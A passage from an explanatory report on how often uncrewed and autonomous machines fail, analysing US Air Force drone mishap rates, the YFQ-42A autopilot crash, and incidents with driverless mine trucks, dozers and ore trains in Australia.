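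6. Both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks had never lost contact. They had stopped because the system had placed a virtual boundary, or "safety bubble", around the vehicles it could no longer communicate with, to keep driverless trucks away from them. Deactivating the last of those vehicles removed the bubble. Nothing else was holding the trucks still, so they resumed their last command.

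The trucks were in *exception* mode. In this mode a truck brakes because of a condition such as another vehicle's bubble in its path, and it can drive on by itself as soon as the condition clears. DMIRS classes this mode as unsafe to approach. The operators should have boarded only if the trucks were in *suspended* mode. A truck stands still in both modes. Its indicator lights show which mode it is in, but the operators did not observe them. The trucks did not detect that someone was about to board.

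Restarting automatically makes sense after a stop of a few seconds, because the whole fleet would spend much of its time waiting if a controller had to release every truck after every brief interruption. On Cassini, by contrast, only people could restart routine work after a fault. A spacecraft can wait for them to do so, and nobody is near it when it restarts.

The regulator also criticised the mine's limited network backup and staff's ability to override critical safety controls. Earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the danger. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make sure workers can recognise those states on the spot. It also asked mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody has to climb aboard.

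## How early drone loss rates were measured and how they fell

Individual accidents show how a machine can fail, but measuring how often it fails requires a count of accidents and a record of how much the machines were used. The US Air Force kept both for the Predator from 1996 until it retired the aircraft in 2018, but nothing comparable exists for AI agents.

The count covers *Class A mishaps*, the most serious category. A mishap belongs to it if someone dies or is left permanently and totally disabled, if an aircraft is destroyed, or if the damage exceeds a set amount, which Air Force Times (2024) gives as $2.5 million. The Air Force then scales the count to a standard amount of flying:

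rate = mishaps ÷ flight hours × 100,000

Expressing mishaps per 100,000 flight hours makes large and small fleets comparable, but the early rates are unstable because the drones flew few hours. In 1996 the Predators flew 200 hours and had one Class A mishap, a rate of 500. Without that accident, the rate would have been zero. At the usual 95% confidence level, one accident in 200 hours is compatible with any underlying rate from about 13 to 2,800.

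The Air Force's table for the Predator becomes more informative as flight hours accumulate. The hours in the third row are approximate and combine figures from two other papers, introduced below.

| Point in the Predator's life | Class A mishaps so far | Hours so far | Rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | 200 | 500 |
| Early 2000s | 11 | 25,047 | 43.9 |
| End of fiscal 2006 | 41 | about 201,000 | about 20 |
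| Retirement in 2018 | 134 | 2,079,054 | 6.45 |

The same 95% range for the last figure is only about 5.4 to 7.6. Over its lifetime the fleet lost 117 aircraft, or one for every 17,800 flight hours, which is about two years of continuous flight.

### Why published rates disagree

Other early drones did much worse. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007), a review of Predator accidents for the Air Force, cites mishap rates through fiscal 2003 for three types. The Navy's Pioneer had 334 mishaps per 100,000 hours, or one every 300 hours. The Army's Hunter had 55 and the Predator 32. The later and larger Reaper and Global Hawk did better. Around 2011 Greg Grigson, an Air Force analyst, said their lifetime mishap rates were below that of the F-16, a crewed fighter, and pointed to their redundant systems, according to the U.S. Air Force.

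Figures for a single type of drone also vary. Nullmeyer and colleagues give the Predator a rate of 23 for fiscal 1997 to 2003, but they also cite a rate of 32 for almost the same years. The fleet had flown only about 65,000 hours by then, so a difference of six mishaps in the count is enough to explain the gap.

Such differences are common because the counts change. Nullmeyer and colleagues found 30 Predator mishaps up to the end of fiscal 2006, while the Air Force's later table has 41. For all Air Force drones in fiscal 2015, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 16 Class A mishaps, while later tables have 18. Investigators can revise an accident's cost or category long after the year has ended.

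The cost threshold has also risen, from $1 million, where it stood from 1994, to $2 million around 2010 and $2.5 million now. Some Predators bounced on landing and damaged their landing gear and the camera ball under the nose, which cost just enough to count under the old limit. The same accident today might fall into a lower class, so the rate would drop without any improvement in flying. Inflation has the opposite effect, because it pushes the cost of ordinary repairs over a fixed limit.

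The cost threshold probably matters little for the Predator, because a destroyed aircraft counts whatever it cost, and 117 of the 134 mishaps destroyed one. The rate of destroyed aircraft, 5.6 per 100,000 hours over the fleet's life, doesn't depend on the threshold.

In the U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, a safety official compares 3.23 losses per 100,000 hours for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk together with more than 12 accidents per 100,000 hours for general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft. The comparison favors the drones because the civil definition of an accident includes any serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. A light aircraft with a badly bent wing counts, though the repair might cost a small fraction of the Class A threshold.

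Montgomery, a Predator commander, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft's reputation was "unfair". He argued that people naturally heard about more Predator crashes because the Predators flew about ten times as much as a typical F-16 wing, which flew about 15,000 hours a year in combat. More flying explains a high number of crashes but not a high crash rate, because the rate already accounts for hours flown. The Predator's rate at the time was about 6.6.

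Montgomery's stronger point was that the Predator's rate was falling faster than the F-16's had when it was new. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, argue that a fair comparison must match aircraft at the same stage of life. They criticize a published comparison for the five years to fiscal 2005, in which the Predator lost 14.2 aircraft per 100,000 hours, the U-2 spy plane 3.0 and the A-10 attack aircraft 1.6. During those years the Predator's total hours grew from 17,476 to 140,735, while the A-10 already had more than 3.7 million.

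Nullmeyer and colleagues compared the Predator's early loss rates with the F-16's, starting each aircraft's record in the first year it flew more than 5,000 hours. For the F-16, that meant using figures from 1977 to 1984. The two declines looked very similar, so part of the Predator's early record is what happens with any new military aircraft, whether or not someone is on board.

### The learning curve

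Engineers often describe this kind of improvement with a power law, in which each doubling of experience cuts the rate by the same proportion. If R is the rate over all flying so far and H is the total hours, then

R = R₀ × (H/H₀)^(−b)

Two rows of the Predator's record are enough to calculate b. The rate fell from 43.9 to 6.45, a factor of 6.8, while the hours grew by a factor of 83:

b = ln 6.8 ÷ ln 83 = 1.92 ÷ 4.42 ≈ 0.43

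The rate fell by about a quarter each time the fleet's total hours doubled, since two to the power of −0.43 is 0.74. Those hours doubled more than six times between the two points.

A power law can fit any two points exactly, so the curve has to be tested against the rest of the record. It predicts a loss rate of about 18 for the end of fiscal 2006, when the actual rate was about 20. Extended back to 200 hours, it predicts about 360, so the alarming rate of 500 in 1996 looks unremarkable.

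But R is an average over the aircraft's whole life, so it can keep falling after improvement has stopped. Between the end of fiscal 2006 and retirement, the fleet had 93 mishaps in about 1.88 million hours, a rate of 5.0 per 100,000 hours. Even if the rate had been 5.0 in each of those years, the lifetime average would still have dropped from 20 to 6.45, because the early years with higher rates made up a shrinking share of the total hours.

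The annual rates are a better guide, and they stopped falling steadily around 2010. According to Air Force Times (2018), the rates for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk started high, fell steeply as crews gained practice, and then levelled off. The combined rate for all Air Force drones was 3.83 in fiscal 2011 and 3.58 in fiscal 2016. On the fitted power law, by contrast, the Predator would have ended its career with a rate of about 3.7 that was still falling, since the rate at any moment is (1 − b) times the average so far.

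The curve also treats flight hours as the cause of the improvement, although engineers altered the aircraft, instructors rewrote the training, and the missions changed as the hours increased. Longer missions can lower the loss rate by themselves. A drone that stays up for 20 hours instead of 10 makes half as many landings per flight hour, so it has fewer landing accidents per hour even if each landing is as risky as before.

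### What caused the crashes

Nullmeyer and colleagues reviewed the Air Force's investigation reports on 30 Predator mishaps, divided into the earlier 15 and the later 15. Investigators mostly blamed the equipment for the earlier mishaps and the people operating it for the later ones. This shift doesn't look like a decline in the quality of crews when the counts are compared with the hours flown, which can be calculated from the rates in the paper.

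| | Fiscal 1997–2003 | Fiscal 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Mishaps blamed mainly on operators | 6 | 12 |
| Mishaps blamed on equipment or maintenance | 9 | 3 |
| Approximate hours flown | 65,000 | 136,000 |
| Operator mishaps per 100,000 hours | 9 | 9 |
| Equipment and maintenance mishaps per 100,000 hours | 14 | 2 |

Operators caused accidents about as often per hour in both periods. The aircraft broke down far less in the later period, so human error made up a larger share of the remaining accidents. The counts are so small that the operator rate could have risen or fallen somewhat, but nearly all of the improvement before 2007 seems to have come from more reliable machinery.

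Holding the operator rate steady may have been an achievement. The number of people taking the Predator's teamwork course rose from about 60 a year to 216 in fiscal 2006. Early pilots had usually completed two or three tours on other aircraft, but by 2006 the average was one. At least half the new sensor operators came straight from basic training.

Human and mechanical causes are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Investigators listed the design of the controls as an additional cause in four of the six early operator mishaps, and it was still a cause or a major factor in almost half of the later ones. Over the whole period, the most frequently cited problem was missing or inadequate written procedures, followed by crews focusing on one thing and missing another. In several accidents, an instructor and a student were each unsure which of them was flying.

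This overlap helps explain why other studies disagree so widely. Between them, Nullmeyer and colleagues and Jaussi and Hoffmann summarise work by Williams; the Defense Science Board (a panel that advises the Pentagon); Tvaryanas and Thompson; and Giese, Carr and Chahl.

| Study | What it covered | Share involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, 2004 | 15 Predator Class A mishaps, 1999–2003 | 67% |
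| Defense Science Board, 2004 | Drone mishaps in general | 17% |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008 | 54 Predator mishaps of all sizes and 41 near misses, 1997–2005 | 50.5% |
| Giese, Carr and Chahl, 2013 | 52 Predator and Reaper Class A mishaps, 2004–2012 | 42% |

Williams allowed an accident to have more than one cause, so the shares for people, aircraft and maintenance add up to 126%. The Defense Science Board counted only mishaps attributable to human error, a narrower category than mishaps in which human error played any part. Giese and colleagues found a human factor in 42% of cases, but operator error was the main cause in only about a quarter of all cases (59% of those with a human factor).

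The last study also casts doubt on the idea that machines improved until only human error remained. Operators were to blame for 80% of the mishaps in Nullmeyer's late group. The last study begins in the same year but covers a longer period, and it found a much smaller human share. Some of the difference may be because it added the Reaper and sorted causes differently. Equipment did keep failing, though. According to Task & Purpose, accident reports since 2021 list 12 Reapers lost outside combat, some through mechanical failure and some through pilots' mistakes.

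### Losses with a pilot in control

None of these studies sorted accidents by whether a person could have intervened, which is what matters for unattended operation. A Class A rate combines accidents in which a pilot crashed a working aircraft, a pilot watched a broken one come down, or the aircraft was operating on its own.

Pilot error caused most of the landing accidents. Nullmeyer and colleagues describe bounced landings in which the crew struggled with delayed controls and a narrow camera view, and sometimes continued the landing when they should have climbed away and tried again. More software might have prevented some of these accidents, since the problem was a person flying by hand over a poor connection.

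A Reaper that came down in the Middle East on 31 August 2025 shows how little a pilot's presence can count for. It was on its way back from a 19-hour mission, its first flight after an engine change. U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the timing:

| Time after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fuel flow jumps, and the engine stops producing power |
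| 5 seconds | The aircraft tries to restart the engine by itself and fails |
| 5 minutes 46 seconds | A second automatic restart fails |
| 6 minutes 51 seconds | The crew's first manual restart fails |
| Later in the descent | A second manual restart fails, and the crew make a forced landing |

A worn wire inside the fuel control unit had starved the engine of fuel. The crew had a working link, a checklist and several minutes, so the flight did not count as unattended under the definition used for the other machines. Nobody could have saved the engine, but the crew chose an isolated patch of flat ground, where the landing hurt nobody. The military then destroyed the wreckage, a loss of $23.6 million.

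Another Reaper fell into the Mediterranean when its propeller separated from the engine. Investigators could not recover the wreckage, but the manufacturer thought a retaining ring had most likely failed, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025). That type of ring had a history of wear and failure. Mechanics would have replaced it at 3,000 hours, and the aircraft was about halfway there.

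Accidents in which the aircraft was truly on its own, such as those after a lost link, are mixed in with all of these. Some crashes fall between human control and full autonomy. More than two thirds of the Predator mishaps that Nullmeyer and colleagues reviewed began en route, when the autopilot was often flying, and crews' use of its settings or changes to the stored route points come up frequently in the reports. In such cases the software follows a person's instructions, and the person's mistake may take effect only when it is too late to correct.

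The Predator's rate of 6.45 is therefore a poor estimate of how often an unsupervised machine fails. It includes many accidents that people caused directly, and it leaves out the faults that crews caught in time, some of which would have destroyed an unattended aircraft.

### Accepting the losses

The early loss rates partly reflect a decision about how much to spend on reliability. The Air Force first acquired the Predator as a technology demonstration, and Tvaryanas and Thompson found that the rush to use it in combat affected the design of the control station, the manuals and the training. Giese and colleagues add that the military ordered early test versions in significant numbers. In 2004 the Defense Science Board concluded that drone programmes had not spent enough to fix the root causes of their accidents. It thought drones could become about as reliable as crewed aircraft, but only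 with substantial further investment.

A rough calculation shows why that investment might not look worthwhile. At three losses per 100,000 hours, the expected loss on a $23.6 million aircraft is about $700 per flight hour. Halving the rate would save $350 an hour. Buying spare engines, extra sensors and more inspections for the whole fleet could easily cost more than that. Few people would accept the same calculation if two people were on board. Air Force Times noted in 2024 that many people see drones as more dispensable because they are cheaper and have nobody in the cockpit.

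The pattern of damage in fiscal 2023 fits this. Drones had 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours and 0.23 in Class B, the next category down. Crewed aircraft had 1.18 and 1.95. Serious accidents to drones therefore outnumbered moderate ones by about 13 to one, while for crewed aircraft the moderate ones were more common. Injuries can put a mishap in Class B, but this rarely happens with drones because no one is aboard. The figures may also mean that faults that would only damage a crewed aircraft more often destroy a drone.

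It is hard to tell from loss rates how reliable drones could have been, because militaries were willing to lose them. A high rate may mean that engineers did not know how to prevent the accidents, or that they knew how but their employer chose to spend the money on other things.

### Recent years

The drone rate of 2.91 in fiscal 2023 was the highest since fiscal 2016. Six of the ten Air Force aircraft destroyed in accidents that year were Reapers. The causes ranged from engine and electrical failures to loss of control. The Predator's retirement in 2018 should have lowered the fleet's average even if no other drone became safer, which makes the return to nearly three more striking.

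Newer figures combine crewed and uncrewed aircraft, so they don't show whether drones themselves have become safer since 2023. In 2025 the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, after a bad 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents*. Preliminary data to late May 2026 show 11 more Class A mishaps and the lowest rate per flight hour this decade. By then the Air Force had also had 14 aircraft destroyed in 2026, many of them presumably in the war with Iran. The mishap rate excludes combat losses, so it can fall even in a year when the fleet shrinks faster than usual.

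### A new autopilot with 43 flights

On 6 April 2026 a new kind of drone, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off near a desert airport in California. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics, which also makes the Predator and the Reaper, had built it for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, whose jets are meant to fly beside a crewed fighter and take directions from its pilot. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

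A fighter's autopilot constantly needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The YFQ-42A's autopilot starts with the required motion and calculates the control movements that should produce it, using a mathematical model of the aircraft. The same movement of a control surface turns a light aircraft more sharply than a heavy one, and a shift in the centre of gravity changes how strongly the nose responds. If the model has the wrong values, the autopilot can carry out every step correctly and still command the wrong movement, much as Hitomi's safe mode did. Just after takeoff, the aircraft is so low that a person has little time to notice and correct the error.

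The autopilot was separate from the project's artificial intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that software from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace chooses manoeuvres and passes them to the flight software, which does the basic flying. The crash is therefore not evidence of how well the AI pilot makes decisions, but it does show that an AI pilot depends on conventional software that can be just as new.

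David Alexander, the president of General Atomics, told Trimble (2026) in an interview for *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the company's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 flights and 9.3 million hours. But that autopilot flies long-endurance drones that make no violent manoeuvres. The YFQ-42's new autopilot has to turn hard without overstressing the aircraft and adjust its limits as the speed changes. It had made about 43 flights by June.

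One crash in 43 flights is a rate of roughly 2%. The 95% range is less than 0.1% to 12%, so the rate is about as uncertain as the Predator's 1996 figure of 500. The 9.3 million hours cannot narrow that range much, because the part that failed was never tested in those hours. The builders of the Lewis satellite had the same problem with their borrowed simulation.

Some experience carries over to a new design. The Reaper came from the same company as the Predator, and although its loss rate started high like those of the other drones, by about 2011 its lifetime rate was already lower than the Predator's. Better maintenance, tested components and trained crews can all move to a new aircraft. The Reaper's backup systems also reflected, at least in part, lessons from the Predator's engine failures. Experience seems to transfer for functions that the new machine performs in the same way as the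 old one. Total flight hours do not show which functions those are, so someone has to compare the designs and list what has changed.

General Atomics corrected the software, and the aircraft flew again on 21 May. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, described the crash as "failing forward", because the programme had chosen to take its risks in testing rather than in operations. That is reasonable when a crash in the desert costs only money. Showing that the aircraft is now reliable would take much longer, because testers would need about 3,000 trouble-free flights to rule out a 1 in 1,000 risk, as with the Remote Agent's rare timing error. A substantial change to the software would also make the earlier flights weaker evidence of reliability.

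The Air Force cleared the YFQ-42A and a rival aircraft from Anduril for production about ten weeks after the crash, without waiting for that kind of evidence, and six companies will compete to supply the software that flies them (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By December a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

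## How driverless mine trucks work and what their incidents show

The evidence on driverless mine trucks is patchier than the Air Force's drone records, which include flight hours as well as accidents. Most of it comes from short incident summaries from one Australian state, a study of a single mine, and figures that mining companies chose to release. Many of the incidents began with a mismatch between the mine and the haulage system's map of it.

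### One truck's round trip

A driverless haul truck relies far more on a map than on what it detects of the road. Surveyors measure the mine, and control room staff turn the survey into a digital model with lanes for the trucks. Each truck finds its position by satellite and keeps to its lane. Crewed vehicles on the same roads broadcast their positions to the haulage system and have a screen that shows where the driverless trucks are going.

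To keep the trucks apart, the system reserves road for them, much as railway signals reserve track for trains. The stretch it has reserved for a truck is the truck's *permission line*. Other driverless trucks cannot enter it, and it appears on the screens in nearby vehicles so that their drivers can stay out of the way. A typical trip goes like this:

1. The system assigns an empty truck to an excavator. The truck sets off along its lane, and the permission line moves ahead of it as more road becomes free.
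2. On the way, the system compares the truck's path with the positions and likely paths of other vehicles. If one of them is heading for the reserved road, the truck slows down or stops.
3. At the loading area, someone calls the truck in. The system creates a lane beside the excavator, and the truck reverses into place under the bucket. The next truck's lane may be on the excavator's other side.
4. The loaded truck drives to a crusher, where the lanes are fixed, or to a waste dump, where the tipping places change as the dump grows.
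5. The truck reverses into position, tips its load and receives its next assignment. When it needs fuel, it drives to a bay where a worker connects the hose.

Driverless mine trucks still rely on people, who build the digital model, call trucks in to load and clear the objects that trucks detect (Pascoe, 2023). Anyone who needs to work in a loading area must first lock it in the system so that trucks stay out.

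The truck uses its own radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to detect things missing from the model, such as a fallen rock or a vehicle that does not broadcast its position. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (*World Safety Journal*, 2022), Pascoe, McGough and Jansz examined 998 truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine. The trucks there could not tell a tumbleweed from a road divider or a parked vehicle, so they braked for all of them. The sensors also had limited coverage to the side. Mine staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that detection works poorly in reverse too, and that trucks had hit obstacles behind them.

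When a truck stops for an object, a person decides whether it can go on, and that person can overrule a correct detection. At Jimblebar, trucks detected banks of earth that nobody had surveyed and added to the site model. The path could look clear on a technician's screen. Once the technician cleared the object, the truck reversed over the bank to reach its tipping place.

### What happened in Western Australia

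Western Australia's mining regulator publishes short summaries of incidents that mines report to it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 incidents that involved automated equipment, 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs.

| What happened to the truck | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A crewed vehicle entered its reserved road | 18 |
| It lost traction on a wet road | 10 |
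| A mechanical or electrical part failed | 10 |
| A person was driving it manually | 3 |
| Other | 12 |

The last row includes the reversing truck at Christmas Creek and the two trucks that moved off as workers boarded them in December 2019. It also includes a lightning strike that blew up a tyre and damaged the cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest counting the strike as an accident that automation prevented, since a driver would have been sitting in the cab.

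The summaries don't give operating hours, so no one can calculate an accident rate from them. They also omit most incidents, because mines have to report only certain kinds. Jimblebar alone recorded 432 incidents with driverless trucks in five financial years, eight times as many as the list for the whole state contains for more than eleven years. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found detailed incident reports only in Australia, and a search of almost 92,000 American mine incidents from 2010 to 2020 found none involving automated mining equipment.

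In seven of the 18 cases where a crewed vehicle entered a truck's road, the two collided. The drivers had screens that showed the truck's path, but the screens did not always help:

- In December 2014 a driver was looking at a screen between the front seats and missed what was happening on the road. The two vehicles stopped about 4 metres apart.
- In January 2015 a driver approaching an intersection could not find the truck's permission line and zoomed out to look for it. Then the truck's headlights turned towards the vehicle.
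- In March 2016 a water cart operator saw a truck on the screen and judged that there was enough room. The truck's sensors picked up the cart late because of the angle, its wheels locked when it braked, and it hit the cart.
- In June 2019 a water cart operator, dazzled by a lighting tower, misread the truck's position on the screen and stopped 3 metres from it.

In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a driverless truck that had the right of way. The driver didn't stop or report the incident, and the mine learned of it only from the truck's recorded data. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably trusted the truck to brake. They add that the same behaviour could easily kill someone on a wet road.

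The permission system does solve the problem it was built for, which is trucks failing to give way to each other. When people drove the trucks at Jimblebar, 74 of the 566 incidents involved this failure. The driverless trucks had no such incidents. But the system can stop only the machines it controls, so a person driving a water cart can see a permission line and still cross it.

The faster a driverless machine moves, the less time people have to step in after a mistake. In May 2018 a driverless drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because someone had given the system the wrong boundary. Workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped the rig about 15 metres from a crewed drill. A truck at 40 km/h would cover that distance in less than a second and a half, too little time for such a call.

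### Why the trucks could not see wet roads

Mines water their roads to keep the dust down, and rain also wets them. A human driver sees the shine or the puddles and slows down. A driverless truck's lidar and radar measure where surfaces and objects are, which a film of water barely changes. The truck can measure its grip only when its wheels begin to slip, and by then it may already be going too fast for the road.

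The trucks at Jimblebar therefore depended on traction control, which responds to slipping, and on people entering a lower speed limit for the wet stretch. Truck drivers used to warn each other by radio about slippery spots, but those warnings stopped when the trucks became driverless.

A speed limit could cause a slide as well as prevent one. In the early days, a truck travelling at 60 km/h started braking only when it reached a 20 km/h zone. If it slowed by 3 metres per second every second, it would get down to 20 km/h in about 41 metres, but only if the road offered enough grip. If it began slowing about 125 metres before the zone, it could enter at 20 km/h with only a third as much grip. An experienced driver does this without calculation. Trucks also slid out of their lanes when they braked hard for objects that the sensors suddenly detected.

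Pascoe and colleagues linked 116 of the 432 incidents involving driverless trucks to road conditions, compared with 32 of the 566 involving trucks with drivers. Per hour of driving, the driverless trucks had about four times as many of these incidents. Some of the difference comes from how the mine recorded incidents, since the haulage system registers every time a driverless truck leaves its lane and nobody does that for human drivers. Pascoe and colleagues still describe slides among the driverless trucks as more frequent and as having different causes.

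Nobody was hurt in the slides Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe, but some were violent. In May 2018, a truck slid on a wet ramp, turned about 90 degrees, reached dry ground while still moving sideways, and rolled onto its cab. In March 2019, after heavy rain, an empty truck slid out of its lane into the path of a loaded one, and the two driverless trucks collided. If the second vehicle had been a water cart or a pickup, the permission system would not have protected its driver, because the sliding truck had left the road reserved for it.

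### An intersection that existed only in the system

In the collision at Jimblebar on 16 August 2014, the truck did what its instructions required, and the road was dry enough, as far as the regulator's findings show. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator sent the truck to an excavator on the pit floor during a night shift. To get under the bucket, the truck had to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop.

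The control system contained both the intersection and the loop, and someone had released them for use. But no signs or markings on the ground showed the intersection, and nobody had told the other drivers about it. The driver of an oncoming water cart expected the truck to carry on past, then realised that it was turning across the cart's path and tried to get clear. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries.

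The water cart had a screen that could have shown the driver the truck's path. WorkSafe WA found that the driver was not fully aware of that path, and it also blamed the mine's procedures for planning roads and entering them into the control system. The truck's sensors detected the cart too late for the truck to stop.

A driver at night judges the road ahead by its edges, signs and lights, and here they all indicated that the truck would go straight on. To know otherwise, the driver would have had to look at the screen just then and trust it over the view through the windscreen. A few signs, or a radio message before the loop came into use, would have given the driver much more time.

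After the collision, mines in Western Australia began using a function that predicts where a vehicle is heading, so that a truck can slow down before the vehicle reaches its lane. This addresses the short warning the truck had, but not the problem of a road layout that exists only in the system's model. To prevent that, a mine has to check every change to the model on site.

### Fourteen seconds at Wilpinjong

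Peabody's Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales used semi-autonomous bulldozers to push rock and soil off the coal. An operator supervised them from a remote station nearby, assigning each dozer to a strip of ground, called a slot, and making the first push by remote control. The dozer then repeated the push by itself, reversing to the start each time, for up to 12 passes before the operator had to reconnect with it.

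On 27 May 2019 a trainee under instruction was supervising three dozers while an excavator operator, sitting in the cab, cleared loose material behind the slots. The mine's rules barred crewed machines from a slot in use, but no collision avoidance system was operating to enforce them. According to the Newcastle Herald's *Reversing unmanned dozer and blind manned excavator in Wilpinjong coal mine crash*, the excavator operator thought all the dozers had moved elsewhere during a break.

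The excavator operator went back to work at 1:30 p.m., behind a bank of earth that separated the excavator from the dozers. About ten minutes later, the excavator passed the end of the bank and entered slot 16 as a dozer was reversing down it. The trainee had been watching a second dozer and had just switched to the third because it had stopped pushing. The workstation showed four camera views of the selected dozer and, in a side panel, two small views of each of the others.

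The dozer hit the back of the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways, into the foot of a rock face. It kept driving into the excavator because it had not reached the coordinates where its next push was due to start. After about nine seconds, its tracks began to slip. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and excavator* states that the system detected the slipping after five seconds and stopped the dozer as programmed. The dozer therefore stopped about 14 seconds after first contact.

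So the dozer stopped because of a traction rule. It had no rule for being blocked by an excavator with a person inside. If the ground had offered more grip, or the excavator had been lighter, the dozer might have pushed for longer.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Dozer and excavator collision* notes that the excavator operator had no other way to stop the dozer. Afterwards the operator could not reach the control station because the radio channel was busy. The operator was not hurt but needed help to climb down because the impact had damaged the ladder.

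The dozer was unattended during those 14 seconds by the definition used for the other machines, although three people (the trainee, the instructor and the excavator operator) were close to the problem. To stop the dozer, the trainee would have had to notice the excavator in a small picture, realise what was about to happen and select that dozer, while looking for a fault in another machine.

Peabody's changes shortened the takeover time. *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that an alarm now sounds when a dozer comes near an excavator, and that the dozer stops automatically if it gets closer. Excavator operators can also stop every semi-autonomous dozer from the cab. An operator in the cab immediately feels and recognizes a collision, so a stop button there is far more useful than another camera view at the remote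 station.

Supervisors of truck fleets have a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite observations of controllers who worked for up to six hours, and in some cases a whole shift, without a break. The controllers answered radio calls, phone calls and people at the desk, and callers in the pit could not tell whether the controller was already dealing with another call.

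### Two accounts of a train collision

Rio Tinto also runs driverless trains, which carry iron ore from its mines to the coast of Western Australia. The first one to deliver ore, in 2018, travelled 280 km. In the early hours of 13 May 2024, one of these trains ran into the back of a stationary train about 80 km from the town of Karratha, derailing 22 wagons. The company and the Mining and Energy Union, which represents workers on the railway, disagree about how dangerous the accident was and what it shows about the system.

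Australian Mining Review's *Mining giant's safety systems 'catastrophically failed' says industry* reports the union's account of the collision, which concerns a command called the "on-site" override. Rio Tinto had recently introduced the command, after an earlier collision at Marandoo, to make it safer to move recovery locomotives up to a broken-down train. When a train of 222 wagons broke down, controllers apparently sent the command to the wrong train, a loaded driverless one to the south. A supervisor had to check and approve the command first, so the union does not accept that one controller's mistake explains the collision. It argues that the command was meant for locomotives with drivers and should never have been available for a driverless train.

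The union also says that six workers repairing the broken-down train got away moments before the impact, and that Rio Tinto did not ask any of them for a witness statement.

Rio Tinto's account is much shorter. It said nobody was nearby or injured. A spokesman said the company's reviews had left it confident that the signalling, the driverless system and the operating procedures were safe, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). The company suspended the override while the investigation continued, and both tracks reopened within a week.

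The suspension was not necessarily the tacit admission the union took it for, since a careful company would suspend a suspect command before knowing whether it was the cause. The claim about the six workers is harder to dismiss. The company may not have counted people who had already fled as being "in the vicinity", but if the six left only moments earlier, they avoided injury because a warning reached them in time. *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reported that the national rail regulator took up the case but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, did not.

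If the union is right about the command, the accident resembles the loss of the Global Hawk, where a safety command also reached a machine it was not meant for. The approval step added a second person, but a supervisor who checks the same screen as the controller can easily make the same mistake.

### Testing the safety figures

Mining companies and researchers have published several figures to show that driverless trucks are safer. They look as if they contradict each other.

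| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pascoe and colleagues, by year | All truck incidents at Jimblebar per million hours | Fell from about 590 to 51 |
| Pascoe and colleagues, averages | The same | 968 with drivers, 866 without |
| BHP | Collisions at Jimblebar and at its mines with driven trucks | 75% fewer at Jimblebar |
| Rio Tinto | Near misses per million truck hours | 2.76 with drivers, 0.27 without |

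Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the fall of more than 90% at Jimblebar between the financial years 2014 and 2018 as an example of how much automation has reduced the risk. The yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 for the whole mine, with driven and driverless trucks counted together. The rate rose at first and was only slightly below its starting level in the fourth year, so almost the entire fall happened in the last year.

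The paper also gives an average of 921 for the whole period, which is higher than the rate in any single year. An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so the yearly rates and the average must be based on different counts of hours or incidents. The paper does not explain the difference.

The last year's rate, 51 incidents per million hours, looks the most doubtful. A chart in the paper appears to show driverless incidents rising from 50 in the first year to 121 in the last. At the reported rate, 121 incidents would take about 2.4 million truck hours, more than twice the total that the averages imply for all five years. That would require about 270 trucks running day and night, at a time when the whole Pilbara, the state's main iron ore region, had only a few hundred driverless trucks. If the hours for that year were too high by a factor of ten, the true rate would be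 about 510 and the steep fall would disappear. The tenfold error is a guess, but the figure of 51 is weak evidence until someone publishes the hours for each year.

The averages are more consistent. Dividing the incidents by the rates gives about 585,000 hours with drivers and 499,000 without, which matches the paper's total of over a million hours. Driverless trucks had 11% fewer incidents per hour. If the incidents were independent, the 95% range, allowing only for chance, runs from 21% fewer to 1% more, so chance could explain the difference.

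But the totals add together very different things. The paper's lists of incident types allow a closer comparison:

| Incidents per million hours | With drivers | Without drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 968 | 866 |
| Truck left its lane | Not a category | 381 |
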